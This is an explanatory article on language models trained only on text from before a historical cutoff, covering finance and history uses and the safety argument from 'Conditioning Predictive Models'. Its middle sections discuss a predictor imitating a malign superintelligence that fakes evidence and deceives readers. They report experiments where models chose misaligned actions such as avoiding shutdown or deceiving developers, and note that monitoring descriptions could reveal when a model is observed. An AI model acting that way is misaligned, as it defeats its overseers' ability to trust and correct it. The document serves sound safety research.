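# Training language models only on text from before a historical cutoff

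## What is a language model with a historical cutoff, and who has built one?

A vintage language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen cutoff date, which may be a few years ago or more than a century ago. The training text includes no later events, science or writing habits, so the model cannot simply repeat them. Historians, economists and AI researchers have built such models for different reasons.

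One of them, talkie-1930, was trained on English text published up to the end of 1930. The Decoder printed some of its answers in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. When asked about 2026, the model described iron railroads across Europe and steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Its answer to a question about a second world war was that none was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away."

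### How a language model gets its knowledge

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Training adjusts numbers inside the function called parameters, and current models have billions of them. Developers train the model on a body of text called a corpus, which software first splits into tokens.

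Pretraining comes next, and it is the first and largest stage. The model assigns a probability to each token of the corpus on the basis of the tokens before it, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, write the quantity that this procedure minimises as

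−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. Each term is large when the model gave the true token a low probability. Nobody enters facts by hand. If many documents in a corpus mention that the armistice came in November 1918, parameters that encode the date predict those documents better, and training moves towards them. The spelling, opinions and prejudices of the corpus enter in the same way. An event that no document mentions exerts no such pull, and this is all there is to the mechanism of a cutoff.

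Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with another question. Developers train it to converse through post-training, a later and much smaller stage that uses examples of instructions and good responses. This stage carries its own risk for a vintage model, because present-day people or AI systems usually write the examples.

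Ordinary models have cutoff dates too, because their developers have to stop collecting training text at some point. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the cutoff was October 2023. The builders of a vintage model deliberately set an earlier cutoff and try to exclude everything after it. Later information that gets in anyway is called leakage.

### Why a prompt cannot stand in for a cutoff

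Telling a modern model that the year is 1913 is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, but it changes only the model's input and leaves its parameters as they were. This is true even of very firm instructions, such as a prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) that sets the end of the model's memory at 31 December of a given year and forbids any use of later events, however familiar.

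In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o to forecast whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that splits the historical quarters roughly in half. They instructed it to ignore everything after 2010. Its accuracy was 97.6% for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after the model's real cutoff in October 2023, accuracy fell to 40%, though this figure is rough because fewer than ten quarters passed between that cutoff and the paper's last revision in December 2025. The 98.0% is stronger evidence that the model was recalling the answers, because no forecaster without access to them comes close to that accuracy.

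The paper also contains a more general argument. Let I_t stand for the information available at time t, and I_all for everything in the training corpus. To find out what one could have predicted at time t, a researcher needs the answer of a model with parameters θ(I_t), the parameters that training on I_t alone would have produced. A modern model answers with θ(I_all), whatever the prompt. A correct forecast from it could equally reflect skill or recall, and the output doesn't show which. Better prompts, such as the recall-based ones in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), might lower the accuracy, but on this argument a lower score would not show whether the model had lost access to the outcome or was imitating a worse forecaster. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors raise the same objection to further training meant to make a model forget.

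Some tasks don't have this problem. Pulling a company's name out of a document gives the same answer with θ(I_t) as with θ(I_all), and the paper calls such tasks future-invariant. But a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may label the tone of a 2007 article about housing negative, where a model trained without them would label it optimistic. Hiding names and dates is a weak remedy. In the paper's test, GPT-4o read the transcript of a call between the furniture company Ethan Allen and its investors, with every name, number, place and date masked, and still identified the company, the quarter and the year. A vintage model is an attempt to build θ(I_t) directly.

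Historians worry about anachronism in text written by language models. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was published, dated the continuations. They compared the spread of estimated dates with that for real passages, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example of period prose and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small comparison model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

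Training a modern model further on period text, known as fine-tuning, did much better. A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about two thousand passages scored 0.002, matching the small period model. But when expert readers were shown four answers to the same question, one of them from a real period source, they picked the real one 56% of the time and an answer from a fine-tuned model 30% of the time. Chance would be 25% for each.

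*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from a larger team, tested newer models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts from 1831–1930. GPT-4o's answers read, on average, as 79 years too modern. The error was four years for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, and nearly thirteen for the conversational version of talkie. A prompt can now produce prose of the right decade, but it is still pastiche, with "thees and thous" where no novelist of the time would have put them and women who are more pious than in the original texts. The team also measured how much probability each openly available model assigned to the real historical answers, and talkie came first. This matters for research that needs to estimate how likely different answers were in a period, and not just generate one plausible reply.

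The argument against using prompts to imitate a period's style has weakened within about a year. The argument against using them for forecasting remains as strong, because the model's parameters still contain later knowledge. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) add in *Time Machine Experiments* that prompting a model to observe a cutoff is least reliable when later knowledge bears on a question only through cause and effect.

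### Why people build them

The term "vintage" comes from *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans. Evans defines a vintage model as one trained on text, and possibly images, up to a particular date. His dates run from 200 AD to 2019. He treats 2019 as the easy case because earlier cutoffs leave less text to train on and increase the risk that later information leaks in. Modern files are allowed if they contain only information that people of the period could have had. A model of Roman times could train on modern photographs of a bee or a cracking egg, because Romans saw bees and eggs. Evans also doubts that leakage can ever reach zero, since the choice of which old texts to preserve reflects later interests.

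Evans suggests two main scientific uses. A model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the course of the COVID-19 pandemic as the early evidence came in, and researchers could check its forecasts immediately instead of waiting years. A model with a 1989 cutoff could be used to try to reinvent the web or behavioural economics. For the humanities, he imagines conversing with the past and measuring how surprising special relativity or Shakespeare's plays were when they appeared.

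Finance researchers build these models to avoid lookahead bias, the error of crediting a model with foresight when its training text already covered the outcome. The bias can arise when analysts test trading methods on past years (backtesting), because a modern model's training text covers those years. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated its effect using 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. Their models labelled each headline good, bad or neutral for the share price. They compared the results from a model whose training text ended the year before the headline with those from the newest model in the same series, whose training text ran up to 2024. A rise of one standard deviation in the signal went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher with the earlier cutoff, and 33.0 higher with the newest model. They think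 it unlikely that the newest model did better simply because it was a better model, since they trained every model in the series from scratch on about the same amount of text. A rival series, ChronoGPT, did not show the pattern, which they attribute to its weak overall performance.

Historians and social scientists want to run experiments on past written cultures. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest adapting models with and without a group of novels about independent women, to see how the novels affect attitudes about marriage. In a preregistered experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people guessed how a model would judge morally contested situations. Half guessed the judgments of talkie, a vintage model, and half those of GPT-5.5, a contemporary OpenAI model. Those who guessed talkie's judgments came away less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The researchers warn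 that the cutoff date may not be the cause, because no available pair of models differs in cutoff date alone, and that talkie's judgments do not establish what people in 1930 believed.

Machine-learning researchers can also use these models for tests that are certain not to be in the training data. If a model trained on text containing no computer programs learns to write one from a few examples, it cannot be recalling a program from its training. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran this test in *Introducing talkie*. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity.

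AI safety is another reason to build such a model. A model that has read nothing about modern AI might predict human research without the risk of predicting what a dangerous AI would write. The existing models were built for other purposes. Neither Evans's talk nor the talkie announcement makes this safety argument, although the AI company Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving supported talkie with funding and compute.

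### The models so far

The first attempts were small. The StoriesLM models (2024) have 110 million parameters each and were trained on historical newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. They are encoders, which turn text into numerical summaries and do not generate text. Time Machine GPT (2024) is a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and old revisions of Wikipedia pages. GPT-1914 has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens put its computing cost at $1,440.

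Models with billions of parameters followed in 2025 and 2026. The table draws on the builders' own papers where possible, and otherwise on the surveys of the field in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026). A dash means these papers give no token count.

| Model | Builder | Cutoff | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | Grigorian and Yaghoobian | 1875 | up to 1.2 billion | – |
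| Mr. Chatterbox | Venturella | 1899 | 0.34 billion | – |
| GPT-1900 | Hla | 1900 | 3.29 billion | – |
| Ranke-4B | Göttlich and colleagues | several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Luo and colleagues | 1913 | 7.24 billion | about 140 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX models | Kocur | 1918 | 0.05 to 0.35 billion | about 13 billion |
| talkie-1930 | Levine and colleagues | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
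| ChronoGPT | He and colleagues | yearly, 1999 to 2024 | 1.5 billion | – |
| DatedGPT | Yan and colleagues | yearly, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion per model |
| PIT-4B | Kelly and colleagues | yearly, 2013 to 2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion by the last cutoff |

Token counts for training can include repeats of the same text. TypewriterLM was trained on about two and a half passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens, and Kocur's models were trained on two passes over 6.7 billion tokens.

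Besides their dates, the historical models and the yearly series differ in their source text and in the number of models needed. Nearly all the text for the historical models comes from scanned pages. Some of these models have a starting date as well as a cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM uses only London texts from 1800 onwards, and Mr. Chatterbox uses only British texts from 1837 onwards. The economists behind the yearly series use text that was digital from the start, and they need a separate model for each year of a backtest. Yan and colleagues trained all twelve of theirs separately, using about 2,000 hours of processor time for each. Kelly and colleagues trained a single model on text in order of date and saved a copy at the end of each year. Evans had suggested a similar way to save money, which was to train up to a given year and then split the run.

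Individuals can build small vintage models. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes a model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff, which he made for about $80. Talkie is a larger project, whose builders include Alec Radford. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, credits Radford with work on the early GPT models. The builders released Talkie under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. They set its cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

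Two entries in the table have appeared since June 2026. Kelly and colleagues published PIT-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version in July. Kocur's Polish models, trained on books and periodicals from 1800–1918, followed in the autumn. He knew of no earlier generative model of historical Polish trained from scratch.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues, the talkie team, wrote that they were training a much bigger model, on the level of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and hoped to release it that summer. That plan was still in their announcement in mid-September, and there is no public sign of a release. *Chronologic* and *Time Machine Experiments*, both from that September, rely on the model from April.

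## Why might ignorance of modern AI make a predictor safer?

The safety argument for vintage models takes up a few paragraphs of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long paper on how people could get very good work out of a very capable language model without first learning to read what it knows internally. The paper's running example of such work is AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Hubinger and colleagues propose having the model predict what skilled humans would write. One danger is that the model instead predicts what an AI would write, and training only on old text is one of eight remedies they consider for it.

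### The model as a predictor

The argument treats a language model as a predictor that has an internal estimate of the state of the world, including the people and machines that produce text, and uses it to infer what text is likely to appear in its corpus. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to predicting what a camera will show. A language model's "camera" is the procedure that turns events into training text, in which people write, some of the writing ends up online, and software collects and filters it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the model makes each output the best prediction it can, and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

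Conditioning means giving the predictor an observation to take as true, usually in a prompt, though it can also be done through the training data. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and asks for a document from a year later, the predictor has to estimate what happened in between. It also has to revise its view of the past. In the paper's example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday.

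Users can condition a predictor only on observations, not directly on facts. The paper borrows the example of a camera guarding a diamond. If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, the picture is the same as if the diamond were still there. Similarly, a news report in the prompt that nobody has built advanced AI is evidence that nobody has, but an AI could also have planted the report.

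### From good work to a malign author

Suppose the prompt is the first page of a paper that gives a complete solution to the alignment problem. To continue the paper, the predictor has to estimate who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain the difficulty. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, high-quality work becomes evidence of AI authorship in more fields.

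They saw a mild case in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the heading "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article, then added that an AI writer had written it. When they instead asked for the author at the top of the article, it gave the name Sophia, so the model may have picked up signs of machine writing from its own text. They caution that OpenAI had trained this model further after pretraining, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI.

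Hubinger and colleagues worry about predicting a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that deceives them in pursuit of its own goals. Predicting an ordinary AI writer is not very dangerous. But a malign superintelligence might publish a false "solution" to manipulate its readers, and a predictor that gave this explanation a high probability would try to write that text. Its imitation would be imperfect, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. The corpus doesn't need to contain any real examples, as long as the model can represent the possibility.

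If malign AIs are likely to exist, a well-informed predictor will give them a high probability, which makes it unsafe when people most need its help. If they are unlikely to exist, the predictor is safe, but the world would have been safe without it too. The paper concludes that conditioning doesn't lower the overall risk unless people can get around this problem. A cutoff is one way to try, because what AI companies do in 2026 has no effect on the training text of a model with a 1930 cutoff.

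### The baseline probability and a worked example

The most obvious remedy is a prompt that describes a world without advanced AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves some alignment researchers alive and working. Prompts like these make it less likely that anyone builds a malign AI later, but they don't make it less likely that one already exists and has faked the evidence in the prompt.

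The baseline probability is the probability the model gives to a malign author before it sees any prompt. No prompt about the future can push the probability of a malign author below this baseline. The paper says the baseline could be quite high by the time anyone has built a predictor good enough to be useful, since uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing might be enough to raise it.

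Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let E be everything the user conditions on, including the outstanding piece of work. Let p be the baseline probability, and q the chance that E comes about through humans alone. Assume for now that a malign AI, if there is one, makes sure that E appears. Then

P(AI given E) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that humans alone would produce E. If p is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0000999), or about 91%. The request alone makes a malign AI the most likely author, even though the predictor initially assigned a very low probability to one existing. If p is 1 in 10 million, the result is about 0.1%.

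| Baseline p | q = 1 in 10 | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |

The AI explanation passes 50% at roughly the point where q falls below p. Since q covers the whole prompt, adding reassuring details can lower it and make the AI explanation more likely. If a prompt describes a war and then a research success, each with a chance of 1 in 100, q is 1 in 10,000. The first column shows why another of the paper's remedies is to ask for less. A low baseline cannot make every request safe, because if no human society could produce the work, q is close to zero and the AI explanation is more likely whatever p is. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit, and hope to reach the level of work that a group of very capable people could do in perhaps five years.

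If each output has a 0.1% chance of imitating a malign AI, someone who draws a thousand independent outputs should expect about one that does. But if the model is already sure whether malign AIs exist and only the user is unsure, either all the outputs are affected or none are, so drawing more adds no risk.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a malign AI could fake any observation. The paper's reason is that a superintelligence could know what people were going to condition on and arrange the world to match. The paper says in a later footnote that the assumption is "clearly not fully true", and that any shortfall works in the user's favour. Suppose the AI would produce E only one time in a hundred. Then p/100 replaces p where p stands alone in the formula, and the 91% falls to about 9%. The argument still holds, but the user can safely ask for less likely things.

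The formula leaves out two other explanations for E. The predictor might treat a paper claiming to solve alignment as a joke or fiction, which would make the output less useful but not dangerous. It might also infer that alignment research is further along than it is in our world. The authors think this could reduce the danger, and it would raise q in the formula.

### Moving the baseline into the past

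The remedy that leads to vintage models is called "Predict the past". Developers build a vintage model, and users ask it only about times up to the present. The relevant baseline is then the probability the model would have given, at its cutoff date, to a malign superintelligence already existing. In the worked example, this moves the baseline from the top row of the table to the bottom row.

A cutoff can be seen as a way to condition a model through its training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest doing this kind of conditioning by removing whatever text makes a desired scenario look implausible, but warn that the model must not simply learn to predict the filter. A vintage model could make this mistake by learning that its "camera" never records anything after 1930. Asked for a document from 1990, it would then write what someone in 1930 might have written under that date. Talkie's description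 of 2026, which includes steamships, looks like an example of this.

The researchers suspected the same of the models they had. In informal tests, text-davinci-002 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic: the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again with the date 2100. Their best guess was that such models mostly write about a version of the present when prompted about the future. To get real predictions, they suggest either training on text in order of date, as Kelly and colleagues have since done for finance, or labeling every document with its date and web address.

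Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could make a model much less competitive, because developers have to give up training text and users have to give up useful prompts. To address the loss of training text, they suggest building datasets now that are large and rich enough to train good models well into the future, but they list whether this is possible as an open question. How much capability the existing vintage models have lost has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

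### A model that reflects on its own existence

A cutoff removes later text, but the model still has one piece of evidence about later history, the fact that somebody built it. The paper suggests that a model might take into account its own size and design, and the amount and kind of text it trained on. A model that did this might predict only histories that lead to its own creation, whatever the prompt asked for. Any such history contains people who build large language models, so the model's predictions would include the AI systems that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

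Pretraining on old text gives a model much less reason to learn what it is than modern text does. A footnote to the online version of the paper, posted by evhub on the AI Alignment Forum, lists things a model could predict better if it were aware of its own situation. They include the writing of other AIs, machine-learning papers, the actions of AI laboratories, and any of the model's own output that turns up in training. A corpus from before 1931 contains none of these. The list also includes the way people selected the data, and an old corpus does offer clues about that, such as scanning errors and the choices of later librarians. Post-training could still teach the model what it is if the examples show it talking as an AI.

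The paper also recommends predicting the past to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies. If investors act on a model's forecast that shares will fall, their selling can make the forecast come true, and a predictor might come to favour forecasts that have this effect. A forecast about the past cannot change what happened then. But the paper notes that this protection works only if the model knows it is not living in that past. A vintage model that did not know the real date would fail this condition, while one that knew the date would have a clue about what came after its cutoff. One model may therefore be unable to provide both this protection and any safety gained from ignorance of modern AI.

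A predictor might assign some probability to the idea that all its training text comes from a simulation, perhaps one that a future AI runs to influence it. Hubinger and colleagues say that a historical cutoff doesn't help in this case, because the simulator could produce any observation from any century. If the model gave this idea a probability of 1 in 100,000, the 0.1% in the worked example would rise to about 9%. The researchers would prefer a model that treats its camera as one specific physical process, but they don't know how to ensure they get one.

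### Why asking a modern model about the past is weaker

It would be easier to train a model on all available text and then prompt it with an alternative past. In the paper's example, a model trained on data up to 2022 receives a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020. Its training data includes two years of text in which no such war took place. The model could accept the war as a hypothetical, treat the prompt as fiction, or take the contradiction as a sign that a deceptive superintelligence has tampered with the record. The prompt was supposed to prevent this last interpretation, and the user may not be able to tell which interpretation produced the output.

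The authors would consider this method very promising if the model handled such prompts well, because users could ask about long stretches of history without AI and developers could keep all of their training data. But its safety would depend on how the model generalises, which nobody yet understands well. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans imagines a similar "compartmentalized" model, trained on dated documents from every period so that a user can request a particular year. He does not count it as a true vintage model, because later knowledge could still affect its answers.

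If a model's training data really stops at the end of 2019, the data contains no evidence against a war in 2020, so there is no contradiction to explain. The paper also considers removing AI-written text from modern data, but the remaining text would still show that AI exists.

### An earlier cutoff means a longer prediction

The table shows why the earliest cutoff that leaves enough text is not necessarily the safest. Safety depends on how p compares with q, and an earlier cutoff can lower both. For example, suppose a model is asked for an alignment paper dated 2026. If its cutoff is 2020, the paper would come from an existing field after six more years of work, but if its cutoff is 1930, people would first have had to invent electronic computers, machine learning and the field itself.

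Suppose the model with the 2020 cutoff has a p of 1 in 100,000 and a q of 1 in 10,000, which gives 9%. If the 1930 cutoff lowers both p and q to 1 in 10 million, the result is 50%. In this example, the earlier cutoff makes the request more dangerous even though it lowers p by a factor of 100. With other numbers, it would make the request safer. Nobody has measured p or q for a real model.

The length of the prediction period also matters, because the baseline covers only AIs that exist at the cutoff date. The further ahead a model has to predict, the more time someone in the predicted history has to build one. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about predictions of the future, and it applies equally to a prediction that runs from 1930 to 2026. A model trained on text up to 1930 might give this a low probability, but a model good enough to predict how computers developed would presumably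 also predict that they could lead to AI. A later section discusses whether a model can work out such things from older text.

It is also hard to train a model to predict far ahead. The paper notes that text in date order mostly gives a model practice at predicting a short way ahead, and that this skill may not carry over to predictions across decades. It considers running many short predictions in parallel, each covering part of a problem. But it warns against using the results of one run as the starting point for the next, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is a very unlikely observation.

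A user could shorten the gap by adding later documents to the prompt, but a document about modern AI would bring back the knowledge that the cutoff removed. Evans's suggestion that a vintage model might delegate some experiments or reasoning to a current model carries a similar risk. He asks only that no modern information leaks in. Even then, the vintage model would be reading text written by an AI, which is a further problem for the safety argument.

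By this argument, the cutoff should be late enough that the work is a plausible next step for people of the time, but early enough that they did not yet see powerful AI as a serious possibility. These conditions conflict for alignment research, because people started to work on alignment in earnest only as AI began to look powerful. Research in mathematics or medicine might suit a vintage model better.

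### Do trained models behave like predictors?

All of this assumes that a trained model predicts text by estimating which explanations for it are likely. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent that only pretends to predict. They reject the idea that a capable model merely imitates one author at a time, because what people write depends on the world around them. They are less sure whether post-training only selects some of the predictor's outputs or turns it into something else.

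*the case for predictive models*, a follow-up post from just over a year after the paper, shares some of this doubt. Accurate prediction minimises the training loss, but that does not show that models achieve their low loss by understanding causes. The post argues that an AI would need causal understanding to become dangerous, so describing models as predictors should become more accurate as they improve. If it never does, there will be more time to find other approaches.

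If models are closer to collections of habits, there may be no baseline probability to lower, but a cutoff could still help because a model that has read nothing about scheming AIs has no such behaviour to copy. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by filtering training text by topic. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The list caught 9.3% of the documents in the main corpus, and they replaced these by repeating other documents.

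They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 situations. One of the two was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers, so random answers would be misaligned 50% of the time. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

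Adding text reduced misaligned choices more than removing it did. Tice and colleagues trained another model on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% artificial documents in which AIs behave well, and its rate of misaligned choices fell to 9% and 6%. Using this method on a vintage model would break its cutoff, because stories about well-behaved AI assistants are modern knowledge too. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices to 51% on the article questions but had no effect on the textbook questions.

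The experiment supports the idea that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves when it plays an AI. It is weaker evidence for the baseline argument, because the filtered model still had basic knowledge of AI and the questions were about what an AI assistant would do. The baseline argument depends on who the model thinks wrote an extraordinary document, and a model can answer questions about AI assistants well and still be wrong about that.

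*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related risk that such a test could miss. A model entering post-training might infer from its earlier training text either that an AI assistant is sincerely well-behaved or that it only pretends to be. Both characters would act alike during post-training, so post-training could not correct a wrong inference. This is an argument and not an experimental result. A vintage model's training text would describe neither character, and it is hard to say what the model would infer instead.

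A more direct test is possible with models that anyone can download. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection includes, for comparison, a second base model with the same architecture and training compute as talkie but trained on modern web text. Levine and colleagues hope that vintage models will help explain where language models' personas and dispositions come from. Researchers could show talkie and the modern model the same outstanding proof or essay and compare the probabilities they give to a human and a machine author. Hubinger and colleagues proposed similar questions for ordinary models, such as whether a model credits people or AIs when it reads that an advanced technology has been achieved. The result would show whether the cutoff makes a difference at today's level of ability, but not what a much stronger predictor would do.

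### Replies since 2023

*the case for predictive models* reports that most reactions to the paper were positive, but that there was little discussion and even the paper's authors had mostly moved on to other work. It attributes this partly to the paper's length, since the paper had to both introduce predictive models and propose a way of using them.

One commenter on the post called the safety proposal "extremely dubious" because restricting how people use a model would make it less useful. If a future model could make safety research ten times faster in ordinary use, people would get less from it by using it only through carefully chosen predictions of humans. To get the same benefit, they would have to wait for a larger model, which would be more dangerous because it would be more capable. Everyone would also have to agree to wait.

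This objection is stronger for vintage models, which lose training text as well as useful prompts. Hubinger and colleagues weigh the risk that a model imitates a malign AI against the risk that somebody less careful builds advanced AI first. A vintage model lowers the first risk but raises the second if it takes longer to become useful.

The person who replied in the comments conceded most of the objection for current models, but argued that larger models are coming whether or not anyone waits for them, and will bring problems such as predicting faked observations. Another commenter still expected a predictor that imitates a deceptive AI to be a major problem if future systems resemble present ones. Both commenters defended the paper's account of the danger more than any particular remedy, and neither discussed a historical cutoff.

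## Which cutoff dates remove which knowledge of AI?

People wrote about thinking machines long before anyone could build one, so even an early cutoff leaves a model with some notion of AI. How much knowledge remains depends on the date and on whether "knowledge of AI" means the idea of a machine that thinks or rebels, technical knowledge of how people build and test modern AI, or exposure to text that AI systems wrote.

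The idea of AI is enough for a model to consider that a machine might have written a document. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor doesn't need a real example of a malign superintelligence to imitate one.

Technical knowledge makes a powerful AI author more plausible to a model. Text about how to train neural networks, and how quickly the results improved, gives the model more evidence that somebody has built a powerful one. Technical knowledge also includes how people test and monitor AI systems. Tice and colleagues see a case for removing detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is observing it.

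Machine-written text more directly affects the probability that a model assigns to AI authorship. As AI systems write more of the internet, their text makes up more of each new training corpus. Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictor to then raise its estimate that any given article has an AI author, regardless of the article's quality. Machine-written text also gives the model examples to imitate.

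### Thinking machines before 1931

Satirists had the idea of a machine that writes by the early eighteenth century. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor has built a large frame of wooden blocks with words pasted on them. His students turn the handles and copy out any phrases that make sense. He claims the device would let an ignorant person write books on philosophy, law or theology.

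Ada Lovelace's notes of 1843 describe the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but she denied that it could originate anything, because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A model that learned about computing machines from her notes would also learn a reason to doubt that they think.

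The idea of machines overthrowing humans came from Samuel Butler. His letter "Darwin among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in 1863, argues that machines are evolving much as animals do, only faster, and will become the masters of humanity. It calls for people to destroy them all. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of one country scrapped every machine invented in the previous 271 years after a scholar persuaded them that machines might become conscious and take over.

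A model with a 1900 cutoff may have read that machines could surpass their makers, but in a satirical novel and a half-joking letter, among a great many texts in which machines are looms and locomotives. It would have almost no reason to believe that anyone had built such a machine, so its baseline probability that a malign AI already exists should be tiny.

Two works from the next thirty years bring the idea closer to its modern form. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who live alone in underground rooms and depend on a single Machine for food, air and conversation. They come to worship it, and they die when it breaks down, though the Machine has no evident wish to harm anyone. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory mass-produces artificial workers, who rise up and kill every human being but one. The play introduced the word "robot", though its robots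 are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. They announce their revolt in a printed leaflet that declares humanity their enemy, so the play contains a document with a malign artificial author.

A work can first appear years before it is available in the language or format that a corpus uses. Čapek's play appeared in Czech in 1920, but no English translation was published until 1923. Forster's story came out in a magazine almost twenty years before it appeared in a book of his own stories in 1928, so a corpus made mainly of books could miss it if the cutoff fell between those dates. TypewriterLM has a 1913 cutoff, so its corpus could include Forster's story but not Čapek's play, while Talkie's cutoff at the end of 1930 allows both.

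A cutoff at the end of 1930 removes technical knowledge of AI and machine-written text about as well as one in 1900. Nobody writing by 1930 had any idea how people would build AI, and there was no relevant machine-written text. Before the 1940s, a "computer" was normally a person whose job was to do calculations, and nobody used the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a field of research until American scientists proposed a summer workshop on it in 1955.

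### What a 1970 cutoff lets in

By 1970 researchers had set out most of the argument for worrying about AI. Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) proposes judging a machine by whether an interrogator can tell its typed answers from a person's. It replies to Lovelace by name and suggests building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine, as is still usually true of people who train language models.

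I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during World War II, wrote "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

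Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. This forecast matters when a vintage model is used to predict later work. A model trained on text up to 1970 would have little reason to believe that an ultraintelligent machine existed at its cutoff date. But if it believed Good and had to predict a paper from 2026, it would have to assume a better than even chance that one had been running for more than 25 years. A model that had read only Butler would have no such date.

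A 1970 corpus contains real but old technical knowledge of AI. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple trainable neural network, in 1958. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how to generate passable strings of English from the statistics of which letters and words follow one another, a distant ancestor of today's language models. Text by machines had also begun to appear, as in the sample conversation in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. The film and novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) added HAL 9000, a ship's computer that lies to its crew and kills most of them, which makes it a much closer model for a deceptive AI than anything in Čapek.

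### What a 2020 cutoff still removes

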